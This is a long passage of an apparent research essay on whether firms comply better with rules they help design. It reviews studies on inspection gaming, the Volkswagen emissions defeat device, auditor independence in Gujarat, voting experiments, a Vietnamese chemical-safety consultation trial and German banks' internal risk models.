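Inspectors' attitudes to wrongdoing mattered too. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, divided inspection teams into three groups. Some believed in reintegrative shaming, or making disapproval clear while treating the offender as someone who can do better. Others stigmatised offenders as bad people, and the rest preferred to be tolerant and understanding. Compliance rose significantly after visits by reintegrative teams and fell by about as much after visits by stigmatising ones, with homes visited by tolerant teams in between.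 The drop after stigmatising visits is the best sign in these studies that enforcement can provoke defiance. The results for tolerant teams suggest that inspectors should not respond by overlooking breaches.

### A regulator that is both tough and fair

Competition enforcement in Australia provides evidence from much larger firms. Allan Fels, who chaired the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission from 1995 to 2003, publicised its cases aggressively, partly to make firms afraid of breaking the law. Business critics said this was unfair to firms that had cooperated. One lawyer said the agency sometimes sued over minor breaches to warn other companies, and that this had "positively deterred compliance".

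Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses shortly after Fels retired. Some firms saw the agency as threatening, others as unthreatening, and a minority as both strong and fair. Firms that feared the agency did somewhat more to manage their compliance. Those that thought it strong and fair did better still, and had better attitudes to complying. However, a firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. The survey measured how firms managed compliance, and a firm with an impressive compliance system can still break the law.

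Nielsen and Parker (2009) analysed the survey separately in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, looking at how firms thought the agency had reacted to them during investigations. They found little sign that the agency used the tit-for-tat approach behind the enforcement pyramid. Where it did, there was a small amount of evidence that firms' behaviour improved, but their attitudes did not. A style closer to restorative justice, which tries to repair harm and relationships, improved attitudes but not behaviour.

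The nursing-home study found the same gap between attitudes and behaviour. That is a problem for the legitimacy mechanism, because even if co-design makes managers think better of a regulator, they may not evade its rules less.

*Regulation and Compliance Motivations* (May, 2005) found that both fear of the consequences and a sense of civic duty motivated boatyards and marinas to protect water quality. The study surveyed 61 boatyards and 144 marinas in California and Washington State about what they did to protect water quality and why. Boatyards needed permits and faced mandatory rules, while most marinas got only advice and encouragement to follow voluntary guidelines. Mandatory regulation worked better than the voluntary approach alone.

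A government agency had written the guidelines for marinas, so the study mainly compared enforced requirements with unenforced ones and did not test who should write them. Boatyards and marinas also do different work, although May adjusted for differences such as the seriousness of their pollution problems and their capacity to deal with them.

### What inspections achieve

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because agencies tend to inspect workplaces that have had accidents or complaints. Inspected workplaces can therefore look more dangerous than others even if inspections make them safer. California's workplace safety regulator avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections in high-hazard industries at random.

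*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not picked. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable effect on jobs, sales or the survival of the firms. Costs fell much more than the injury rate, which would be hard to explain if employers had only discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries.

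This is strong evidence that inspectors can make workplaces safer by enforcing imposed rules, but it doesn't show how. An inspector's visit may frighten managers, but the inspector may also point out a missing machine guard that nobody had noticed. The second explanation would help reconcile the Californian result with the Australian one, where directors' fear of sanctions predicted very little.

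Other research suggests that binding rules can achieve much more than social pressure. *Building Better Compliance*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes a multi-country study by Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, who are known for arguing that communities and activists push firms to go beyond the law. The biggest improvements in their data, cuts of 80 to 90% in some polluting discharges, came in response to regulation. The essay also points out that Chester Bowles had no systematic research behind his estimate, cited by Ayres and Braithwaite, that only 5% of firms would try to evade a rule. The true share is probably higher where compliance is expensive and breaches are hard to detect.

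The threat of an inspection can change how American nursing homes behave before inspectors arrive. Inspections are unannounced, but 74% take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one, so managers can roughly predict them. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, used daily payroll records and patient assessments to measure each home's effort. Homes reduced their effort after an inspection, when another was very unlikely, and increased it as the next one approached. Patients were more likely to die during the period of low effort, and changes in the types of patients in the homes did not explain this.

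Gandhi and colleagues used these patterns to model how homes would behave under other inspection schedules. They estimated that the threat of inspection saves 886 lives a year compared with no inspections. With the same number of inspections, fully unpredictable timing would save 10% more lives, while a perfectly regular schedule would save 12.9% fewer. Unpredictable timing works better because homes respond strongly to a modest risk of inspection and less to each further increase. However, it would leave the regulator with 2.7% less information about quality in an average week. Mine inspections in the United States have also followed a partly predictable cycle, so some mine operators may have had the same opportunity to relax.

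*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) studied the effects of citing American nursing homes for 14 kinds of violation. Some citations led to lasting improvements in the care concerned, but others had little effect, particularly those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines.

### Preparing for the inspector

Chen and Dillender also found that nursing homes temporarily raised their staffing levels to look better during inspections. On the peak day, the average home added 10.2 hours of nurses' work and 6.6 hours of nursing assistants' work. Admissions fell by 9%. The number of patients who left temporarily rose by 4%, and most of them went to hospital before returning to the same home. Both changes left more staff for each remaining patient. Staffing returned to normal or slightly below it the day after the inspection ended.

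This is gaming, because the homes met the standard while inspectors were there and dropped back afterwards. It was more pronounced in for-profit homes, in homes with poor previous ratings and in places where extra staff were easier to find, which suggests that incentives and opportunity mattered more than resentment. Even so, Chen and Dillender estimated that going to a home with an above-median rating reduced a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. The ratings could therefore help families choose between homes, but they were a poor guide to whether a home met the standard on an ordinary day.

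Volkswagen gamed an even more predictable test. American regulators measured cars' exhaust emissions in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

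Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen first gave regulators other explanations, but in 2015 it admitted installing the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. The company had gamed the test, but it had also broken the law against such "defeat devices" and concealed the breach. A stricter emissions limit would not have stopped it, since the cars could still have passed the test. Regulators needed a test that the software could not detect, such as one on ordinary roads.

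### Who chooses the auditor

Firms can also evade a rule by influencing the person who checks their compliance. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the work.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half of the plants kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once:

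- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors.

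The pollution limits and the body that wrote them stayed the same throughout. Anyone who relied on the auditors' reports would have thought that the original system worked almost perfectly and that the new one had caused many more violations. This matters for co-designed rules because firms that write their own rules often also choose who checks their compliance, as the operators of hazardous plants in France do.

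Adding inspections in Gujarat achieved less than fixing the audits. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports another experiment, in which Duflo and her colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants, and those plants complied only slightly more. The researchers had required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, and these visits found fewer extreme polluters than the ones officials chose themselves. Inspectors should therefore visit at unpredictable times but still go more often to firms they have reason to suspect. Carrigan and Harrington add that targeting also gives compliant firms a reason to stay compliant, although the discretion it requires leaves an agency more open to pressure from interest groups.

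### Which kinds of evasion co-design could reduce

Imposed rules work best when inspectors come at unpredictable times, firms can't recognise or control the test, and auditors don't depend on the firms they check. Clear criteria and substantial penalties also help. Co-designed rules need all of this too, because a firm that helped write a rule can still save money by breaking it.

Co-design could plausibly reduce open non-compliance where the rule itself is the problem. If a manager has to run a pointless test every month, an inspector who listens politely can't do much to help. If the plant's engineers had helped write the rule, they might have replaced the test with one that found faults. They would also be less likely to misunderstand the rule. These gains come mostly from the better-law mechanism.

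Co-design might also win over resistant managers, though a regulator can probably get some of the same benefit by treating firms fairly during inspections. Goodwill might reduce concealment by making managers more open. *Why openness with health inspectors pays* (1994) reports that openness was typical of the good Australian homes and helped inspectors improve care. But good homes have less to hide, so their openness may partly result from good care.

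There is much less reason to expect co-design to reduce gaming by firms that do it to save money. Volkswagen's engineers could have seen the advantage of cheating on the emissions test whether or not they resented it, and helping to design the test would have taught them more about how to detect when a car was being tested. A firm that helps draft the rules could also ask for predictable inspections or the right to choose its own auditor, either of which would make evasion easier.

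Defiance may not be the main problem. *Regulating Aged Care* compares twenty years of nursing-home regulation in the United States, Britain and Australia, and concludes that gaming and ritualism were greater challenges than defiance. Ritualism means following procedures while losing sight of their purpose, as when staff complete a care plan that nobody reads. If high-hazard industries are similar, co-design would have to make managers care about a rule's purpose as well as accept the regulator's authority. None of these studies tested whether it can, because none varied who wrote the rule. A direct test would give some firms a say in a draft and others none, as researchers later did in Vietnam.

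## Experiments that compare chosen rules with imposed ones

Farmers break irrigation rules less often if they wrote the rules themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, cite both findings and explain why neither proves that having a say makes people comply. Farmers who agree on a rule may be unusually cooperative, and might have followed an imposed rule just as well. Likewise, firms that volunteer to write their own safety rules may already be more careful. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gets a say. Researchers have done this with students playing for small sums of money and with firms in Vietnam.

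### A vote that a computer could override

Dal Bó and his co-authors recruited 276 students at Brown University and divided them into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student played a prisoner's dilemma with another member of the group. Each earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. Defecting therefore earned a student more whatever the other student did, and by the tenth round only 7% of students cooperated.

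The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cut the reward for doing this from 60 points to 48, slightly less than the 50 points each student earned if both cooperated. If the other student defected, cooperating still earned only 10 points, compared with 40 for defecting. If *p* is the chance that the other student cooperates, cooperating earns more on average only if 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) is greater than 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*). This requires *p* to be above about 94%, so the fine could work only if students strongly trusted each other to cooperate.

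After each group voted, a computer decided at random whether the votes would count. If they counted, the majority decided whether to introduce the fine, and the computer broke any tie. If they did not count, the computer decided at random whether to introduce it. The students learned whether their group had the fine and whether the vote or the computer had decided this. They then played another ten rounds.

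Directly comparing groups that chose the fine with groups that had it imposed would be misleading. Where the vote brought in the fine, 76% of the students had voted for it, compared with 52% where the computer imposed it, and people who want a fine for defectors may be more cooperative anyway. But everyone voted before the computer stepped in, so the researchers knew what each student wanted even in groups whose votes didn't count. They could compare supporters of the fine across the two kinds of group, and do the same for opponents. Differences in how many students supported the fine couldn't explain any gap that remained.

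The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round after the vote.

| | Students who voted for the fine | Students who voted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, chosen by vote | 82% | 41% |
| Fine, imposed by computer | 58% | 42% |
| No fine, decided by vote | 24% | 15% |
| No fine, decided by computer | 24% | 4% |

Supporters cooperated much more when their group had chosen the fine than when the computer had imposed it. Opponents cooperated equally often in both cases, except in a few later rounds, when they cooperated more under a chosen fine, partly because they met more cooperative partners. Dal Bó and colleagues calculated that, for the same mix of supporters and opponents, the fine raised cooperation by 50 percentage points if the group chose it and by 36 points if the computer imposed it. Choosing the fine made it about 40% more effective, but most of the benefit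 came from the fine itself.

Students who saw the fine win a vote may have cooperated more because they learned that others in their group supported it. The researchers tested this in extra sessions with 148 students, in which the computer usually imposed the fine but told students roughly how their group had voted. Among supporters who learned that at least two of the four members had voted for the fine, 62.5% cooperated, compared with 82% when the vote decided. This information therefore explained only about a fifth of the gap.

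The rest of the gap may have come from a stronger sense of obligation or from better coordination. Members of a group that has just chosen a fine have an obvious reason to all start cooperating, and each may expect the others to see this. Cooperating was worthwhile only for students who were more than 94% confident that the others would cooperate, so even a small increase in confidence could have changed what many of them did. The experiment shows that the vote mattered, but not that students saw the chosen fine as more legitimate.

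### Rules that are worth breaking

The fine at Brown made cooperation the best choice for anyone who expected the other player to cooperate. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) tested a harder case, in which people could always gain by breaking the rule. They formed groups of three and gave each member 20 points to keep or put into a shared fund. Each member received half a point for every point in the fund. A member who put in all 20 points got only 10 of them back, but if everyone did so, each ended up with 30.

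The rule required everyone to contribute everything to the fund and automatically fined those who did not. Contributing nothing left a member 4 points worse off than complying under a severe fine of 14 points, but 6 points better off under a mild fine of 4 points. The severe fine stopped almost all free-riding. The mild fine made little difference when the experimenters imposed it, but when the group voted for it, the fund worked about three times as efficiently as it did without any rule.

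*Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006), the published version of the study, explains this mainly through expectations. People who saw the rule win a vote expected others to follow it, and people tend to comply when they expect others to. This suggests that co-design helps most where enforcement is weak. If a gas plant already loses money by skipping its alarm tests, giving it a say in the rule can improve compliance only a little.

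Voting can also have a negative effect when a group rejects the rule. Gallier (2017), in *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*, notes that Tyran and Feld found this, and cites another experiment in which cooperation collapsed after groups rejected a minimum contribution. If a trade association's members voted down a safety code, each firm would learn that the others did not intend to do much about safety.

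Gallier used the same 4-point fine as Tyran and Feld but added a computer that could override the vote. He also varied whether members of overridden groups learned what the majority had wanted. This let him separate the effect of choosing the rule from the effects of the rule itself, the kind of people who chose it, and what members learned from the vote. Overall, choosing the rule had no effect on contributions. Groups that voted for it contributed much more than groups that voted against it, but largely because the rule itself raised contributions.

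Members reacted in different ways that this average does not show. People who learned that the majority had outvoted them tended to contribute less if the computer then made the decision. This drop was offset if the majority's vote decided the matter, and Gallier concludes that people are more willing to keep a rule they dislike if most of their group chose it. Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, describe the opposite pattern in his result, with a benefit among supporters and harm among those who were outvoted. Gallier's own account is the better guide to his findings, but it conflicts with the Brown experiment, where only supporters responded at first.

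This disagreement matters for safety rules because the firms most likely to evade a rule are probably those that opposed it. If choosing a rule only makes its supporters more committed, it will improve compliance mainly among firms that were already likely to comply. It could also improve compliance among the firms that regulators worry about if it makes opponents accept the majority's decision.

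### Three ways a vote could change behavior

Markussen and Tyran's review covers about two dozen papers that found people cooperate more under rules they chose, and more than a dozen that found mixed results, no effect or a negative one. The reviewers conclude that the benefit is not a "stylized fact", meaning a pattern regular enough to take for granted. They describe three channels through which it can arise:

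- Selection: cooperative people are more likely to vote for rules that promote cooperation, and would have complied well anyway.
- Signaling: by voting for a rule, people show that they intend to keep it, which encourages others who will cooperate if they are not alone.
- Motivation: taking part in the decision makes people more willing to follow the rule, for example because they see it as more legitimate.

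The legitimacy mechanism is a form of motivation. Selection doesn't change anyone's behavior, so it can't justify co-design. Signaling changes behavior without making firms respect the regulator. For example, a gas plant manager might test alarms properly after learning that competitors have agreed to pay for the same tests. A regulator might get a similar result by imposing the rule and publishing reliable evidence that competitors comply.

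Signaling should work best in small groups, where a player can infer more about their partner from the result of a vote. Markussen and Tyran report an experiment by Jensen and Markussen (2021) in which groups voted on the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma and then played it in random pairs. Choosing the payoffs increased cooperation in groups of every size, but much more in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. The largest groups had ten people, and Markussen and Tyran say that little is known about large electorates.

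Discussion may also help. In one experiment in the review, voting raised contributions only if members could also talk and make nonbinding promises. Firms on a negotiated rulemaking committee can do this, but firms that send written comments to an agency usually can't. Results are less clear for groups that elect someone to decide for them, which is closer to how a trade association writes a code. In several experiments, elected leaders secured more cooperation or acted more generously than appointed ones. In another, elected leaders were no more generous, because selfish candidates could pretend to be public-spirited before the vote.

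The effect also seems to depend on culture. When Vollan and colleagues (2017) repeated Tyran and Feld's experiment in China, people cooperated more under imposed rules than under rules they had voted for. The researchers attributed this to China's long history of authoritarian norms. But studies in Uganda, Indonesia and Egypt have found benefits from voting, so the benefits are not limited to Western democracies.

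The laboratory games differ from safety regulation in ways that probably make voting look more useful than it is. The players voted on a rule that the experimenters had written, so nobody could draft a loophole. They also couldn't hide a breach, because the computer recorded every choice and collected every fine. Most importantly, the players benefited when others kept the rule. A strict rule for chemical plants would mostly protect their workers and neighbors, and the plants could just as easily agree on a lax rule that saves all of them money.

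### A draft chemical rule in Vietnam

Edmund Malesky and Markus Taussig ran a two-year experiment on a real safety regulation in Vietnam (*Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, 2019). They worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close ties to the government. The labor ministry was drafting the regulation to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. Its provisions included storing reactive chemicals apart, protecting storehouses from lightning, and providing taps where workers could wash off splashes.

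Vietnamese law already required ministries to publish drafts for comment, but they often failed to do so. The researchers began with a tax list of 18,701 firms in and around Hanoi, removed those that had closed or didn't use chemicals, and found 2,635 that qualified. Of these, 1,200 agreed to take part. Between October 2014 and January 2015, the chamber's staff visited each firm, and the researchers assigned the firms at random to one of three groups:

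- Invited to comment (517 firms): the firm received the draft and a summary of 11 important clauses, and its manager watched a video about them. The manager then answered questions about each clause's cost and quality and could suggest improvements.
- Informed only (295 firms): the firm received the same documents and video, but nobody asked for its opinion.
- Placebo (388 firms): the manager watched a video about the chamber's general work on draft regulations and heard nothing specific about this one.

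The researchers included the informed-only group to separate the effect of having a say from the effect of knowing more. The invited firms later received a report on how the government had responded to comments. The researchers sent the same report to 97 of the informed-only firms to check whether this extra contact explained the results.

About 13 months after the first visits, the chamber offered every firm a free visit from a chemical safety expert. The expert would advise on how to comply with the new regulation and score the factory on ten of the eleven clauses, because the ministry had dropped the other one. The experts did not know what the experiment was testing or which group a firm belonged to. About 30% of firms in each group had closed, moved, changed business or declined to take part again, which left 830.

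### What changed after a year

At both visits, managers said whether they agreed that officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose from 50% to 73% among invited firms and from 52% to 69% in the other two groups combined. Being invited added about 7 percentage points. Agreement rose by more than that in every group, perhaps because all of the firms had unusually friendly contact with a body close to the government.

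This is some evidence that having a say in a rule improves firms' opinion of the regulator, but it comes from one question about officials' competence. A manager can think an official competent without feeling obliged to obey. A firm's opinion of officials at the first visit did not predict whether it later let an auditor in or how well it complied. Studies of Australian nursing homes and large businesses found a similar gap between attitudes and behavior.

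The clearest change in behavior was in access to factories. Every manager in the second round met the auditor and answered a survey, but 38% then refused to let the auditor see the factory. After adjusting for size, location and industry, invited firms were about 9 percentage points more likely to allow access than informed-only firms and 8 points more likely than placebo firms. Malesky and Taussig had not listed access as an outcome before the experiment began, so this result deserves a little more caution than one they had planned to test.

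| | Invited to comment | Informed only | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the second round | 360 | 205 | 265 |
| Had heard of the draft | 58% | 45% | 20% |
| Let the auditor into the factory | 66% | 58% | 60% |
| Average compliance, counting refusals as zero | 40% | 35% | 36% |
| Implied compliance among audited firms | about 60% | about 60% | about 60% |

In their main result, Malesky and Taussig report that invited firms complied with 42% of relevant clauses, compared with 36% in the placebo group. However, the simple average for invited firms was 40%, and the adjusted gap of 5.5 percentage points is between invited firms and firms that were only informed. The online appendix to *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* reports a gap of 3.8 points between invited firms and the placebo group. This gap is statistically significant in the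 main model, but not once the researchers allow for differences between individual auditors.

Informed-only firms were more than twice as likely as placebo firms to have heard of the draft, yet they complied no better. This counts against the idea that firms follow rules they helped write mainly because they understand them. But a short video teaches firms much less about a rule than writing one does, and 42% of invited firms did not remember hearing of the draft a year later.

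### How refusals affect the result

The compliance figures depend heavily on how the researchers treated firms that refused an audit. They counted each of these firms as complying with none of the clauses, reasoning that a firm that refuses an audit probably has something to hide. A group's average therefore rises if more of its firms accept audits, even if no factory becomes safer.

Differences in how many firms let the auditor in could account for the whole difference in average compliance between the groups, because firms that refuse count as zero. If 66 of 100 invited firms let the auditor in and comply with 60% of the clauses on average, the group's average is about 40%. If 60 of 100 placebo firms let the auditor in and comply at the same rate, that group's average is 36%. The trial found these averages. Dividing each group's average compliance by its rate of access gives about 60% in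 all three groups, as the last row of the table shows.

Among the firms that were audited, invited firms were no safer on average than placebo firms. The invitation might still have made factories safer. If it persuaded some less safe firms to allow an audit, those firms would have lowered the average and hidden an improvement at the others. Malesky and Taussig tried to correct for this by comparing similar firms that had all allowed an audit, and by looking only at districts where nearly every firm did. The estimated gains were roughly 5 to 6 percentage points, about as large as in the full sample, but there were too few firms to rule out chance.

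They also recalculated the result under different assumptions about the firms that refused. The effect of being invited stays statistically significant as long as those firms complied with less than about 32% of the clauses, roughly half the rate of audited firms. It disappears if they complied with about 60%. The true figure is probably in between. Firms that refused had a lower opinion of the regulation, but they were also more likely to say that officials use regulations to extract bribes, so some may have kept auditors out of safe factories because they expected to have to pay a bribe.

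Better access is valuable because a regulator can't fix problems it never sees. It is also the trial's only direct evidence about concealment. But the auditors came as advisers, promised not to pass anything on to regulators, and worked for the same chamber that had asked for the firms' opinions. Some managers may have let them in to return the courtesy, and might not do the same for an inspector who could fine them.

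### Being asked was enough

Only 28% of invited firms made a comment clear and substantial enough for the government to use. The rest answered the fixed questions or made vague remarks. Yet the estimated effects of being invited grew when the researchers excluded the firms that had made useful comments and similar firms in the other groups. Firms that made useful comments were, if anything, less likely than other invited firms to let the auditor in, though the difference could be due to chance once the researchers adjusted for the type of firm.

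This rules out one form of the weaker-law mechanism, in which firms comply better because they won changes that suited them. Most of the invited firms did not change the regulation. It was also the same for all three groups, so a weaker text could not have made one group comply better than another.

However, the result gives little support to the idea that firms become attached to rules they wrote. Most of these firms wrote nothing, and those that contributed most showed no sign of greater commitment. The effect seems to have come from being asked for an opinion. This fits research on procedural justice and suggests that a government can get the benefit by consulting firms while keeping control of the text. But Malesky and Taussig acknowledge that being asked about each clause may instead have led managers to think harder about it, or to expect stricter enforcement.

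Any commitment also seems to have been limited to the clauses discussed. The auditors scored firms on two other clauses of the same regulation that nobody had discussed with them, and on two fire safety requirements from a different agency. Invited firms did no better on these. If consultation had made managers accept the government's authority in general, or care more about safety, these scores would probably have been higher.

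Among the clauses the firms had discussed, the clearest gains were in lightning protection and washing facilities, each about 11 percentage points over firms that were only informed. There was no clear gain on storing chemicals safely to prevent fires, or on electrical fuses and sockets. Washing facilities protect workers from burns, but chemicals that react with each other in a storehouse could cause a much bigger accident.

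### Smaller firms responded most

The gains were concentrated in firms with 10 to 200 employees, where being invited raised access by 12 percentage points and compliance by 8 points, according to the appendix. There was no clear effect in firms with fewer than 10 employees, and the estimated effect on compliance in firms with more than 200 was large and negative.

The negative result for firms with more than 200 employees is a warning but not a firm finding, because fewer than a fifth of the firms had more than 50 employees and the estimate must rest on a small number. Large firms in the other groups also complied much better than small ones already, so they had more room to get worse than to improve. Malesky and Taussig had expected smaller firms to respond most because Vietnamese policymaking usually excludes them. A visit from the chamber is a sign of respect to a manager whom no official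 has ever consulted, but a large company with its own contacts in the ministry may see nothing new in it.

Most companies that run refineries, nuclear plants or airlines are more like the large firms, and usually have plenty of access to their regulators already. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that a formal invitation to comment would make them more committed.

### Whether the government has to listen

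Malesky and Taussig argued in *The danger of not listening to firms* (2017) that participation improves compliance only if firms see the government as responsive. If so, inviting comments and then ignoring them may achieve nothing. They wanted to test this in the trial by varying how the government responded to comments, but too few firms made comments it could respond to. In their 2019 paper, they describe the early evidence on unresponsive governments as mixed.

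In the trial, the government made few changes in response to firms, but 91% of invited firms agreed that giving comments had improved their opinion of the regulation. Managers apparently felt heard even though most had not influenced the text. The trial covered only one regulation and one year, though, and that feeling may not last. A firm that comments on ten drafts without seeing any changes will probably stop believing that anyone reads its comments. Before the trial, Vietnamese ministries had on average fully accepted 36% of the chamber's comments on draft laws and rejected about half.

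If regulators need to be responsive to firms, they might have to accept weaker safety rules to keep firms committed. The veto in Braithwaite's scheme raises the same problem. Explaining a rejection might preserve some goodwill, but the trial did not test this either.

### How far the Vietnamese result reaches

Enforcement in Vietnam was weak, which is when Tyran and Feld's results suggest that a say in the rule matters most. Before the trial, the labor ministry estimated that firms complied with chemical safety rules only 8% of the time, so compliance had much more room to improve than in an industry where most firms already comply.

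The firms also had their own reasons to comply. Owners of small Vietnamese factories often work on site, so a chemical fire could kill them as well as their employees, and would certainly cost them money. Malesky and Taussig caution that the effect might not extend to rules on pollution or food safety, where the harm falls on other people. Many of the worst risks in high-hazard industries also fall on other people.

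Finally, the trial tested consultation, with the ministry keeping control of the text, so all three groups faced an imposed rule. No firm wrote a plan for its own factory, as American mine operators do, or negotiated the wording in a committee. Those arrangements might make firms more committed than a single interview would, but they also give firms more chances to weaken the rule.

Comments from firms led to changes in three clauses, and the changes mostly look like improvements. The ministry clarified an ambiguous phrase about where an operator stands, and let factories put up a shield instead of keeping solvent mixing at least 10 meters from flames. It weakened the third clause by cutting the minimum distance between welding and chemical stores from 20 meters to 15. One firm had asked for a shorter distance where a wall stood in between, but the drafting committee shortened it even where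 there was no wall. Since all three groups had to follow the same final text, comparing them can't show whether these changes made factories safer or more dangerous.

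## Whether industry input makes the rules weaker

Compliance can rise simply because a rule has been weakened. For example, Vietnam's labor ministry relaxed its draft chemical regulation to allow welding 15 meters from a chemical store instead of 20, so a factory that welded 16 meters away could comply without moving anything.

The draft also required firms to keep water-based fire extinguishers. Officials had taken this from the internal standards of a large state-owned company, which used only chemicals whose fires water can put out. Many other firms used chemicals whose fires water can't put out, so keeping the right extinguisher would have broken the law. Several firms pointed this out, and the ministry corrected the mistake. A factory that already had the right extinguisher could now comply, again without changing anything, but this time through the better-law mechanism, because the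 correction had made the rule safer.

Inspectors would record the same improvement in compliance in both cases, even though one change made workers safer and the other put them at more risk.

### What managers thought of other firms' changes

In *How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers* (2019), Malesky and Taussig used the same regulation to test whether firms improve rules or weaken them. Managers of 121 firms in Ho Chi Minh City, far from the firms around Hanoi that had commented on the draft, compared the old and new wording of 14 clauses in an online survey. Firms' comments had prompted eight of the changes, and advice from experts at ministries and research institutes had prompted the other six. (The researchers' paper on the Hanoi trial credits firms with only three changes, so firms may have had less to do with some of the eight.)

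The survey didn't tell managers which version was newer or who had prompted each change. It asked a random half of them which version was better for running a successful business, and the rest which version gave employees more protection. Malesky and Taussig reasoned that other firms should like the changes firms prompted on business grounds if firms mainly weaken rules, and on safety grounds if firms mainly improve them.

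Managers chose the new wording 54% of the time when firms had prompted the change and 47% when experts had. Adjusting for whether independent chemical safety consultants thought each change made workers safer widened the gap from 7 to 21 percentage points. The table gives the adjusted figures.

| Managers choosing the new wording | Change prompted by experts | Change prompted by firms |
|---|---|---|
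| Asked which version suits business | 42% | 59% |
| Asked which version protects workers | 36% | 60% |

Firms' changes were more popular than the experts' by 24 points among managers thinking about safety and by 17 points among those thinking about business. Malesky and Taussig take the wider gap among managers thinking about safety as support for the better-law mechanism, reasoning that firms had found ways to protect workers that other firms could accept. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between the two gaps was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply. Approval of the firms' changes was almost identical in the two groups, and the gap was wider among managers thinking about safety because they liked the experts' changes less.

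The clauses that some managers thought good for business were also almost always the ones that other managers thought good for workers, with a correlation of 0.92. This may be encouraging, because it suggests that safety and profit conflict less than people assume, but it means the survey had little power to separate the two mechanisms.

Managers' opinions do reveal something about safety. Managers chose the new wording more than 80% of the time when the consultants judged that it made workers safer, whoever had prompted the change, and less than 30% of the time when the consultants judged that it made workers less safe. Managers could evidently recognize a dangerous change, and they did not automatically prefer the laxer text. But choosing a clause in a survey has no consequences for managers, who may still ignore a rule they approve of. Only a quarter of the invited firms took part, and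 managers who answer a business association's questions about protecting workers may want to look responsible.

The consultants' ratings are better evidence of stringency and are less favorable to firms. Of the eight changes that firms prompted, the consultants thought two made workers safer, three made them less safe and three made no difference. Of the six that experts prompted, they thought two made workers safer and one made them less safe. One of the firms' changes removed the requirement that trucks carrying flammable liquids have a grounding wire, which prevents sparks from static electricity. Fourteen changes are too few to establish a pattern, and counting them gives trivial and serious ones equal weight. Still, these ratings give no sign that firms' suggestions made workers safer overall.

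### German banks that measured their own risk

Banking is the best-measured case of firms writing part of a rule and a regulator approving it. Regulators require banks to fund some of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers do. German banks used to need the same amount of capital for almost every unsecured loan to a company, however risky the borrower was. In 2007, an international reform called Basel II let them use their own statistical models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. An official formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement, so banks needed less capital when they estimated a lower risk.

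The arrangement closely resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. Each bank designed its own models, but the supervisor had to approve them, and the bank then had to hold the capital the models implied. For approval, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. It also had to check its approved models annually and adjust any whose predictions did not match actual defaults.

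*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared these predictions with what happened to the loans between 2008 and 2012. Only 45 large banks adopted the new system, and supervisors approved their models in stages. For several years, each of these banks therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others still under the old rule. The banks estimated default risk for both kinds of loan, but a low estimate reduced the required capital only for the first.

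| | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

In all five years, the banks underestimated the risk of loans for which a lower estimate saved them money. They made no such error on their other loans, so the financial crisis can't explain it. Differences between borrowers can't explain it either, because when two banks lent to the same company in the same year, the risk estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it determined how much capital the bank had to hold. The higher interest rates on those loans suggest that the banks knew the loans were riskier than their estimates implied.

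Banks underestimated the risk of default most when the estimate was already low, which is where the official formula lets a small reduction save the most capital. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default in a year, but 0.53% did. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty.

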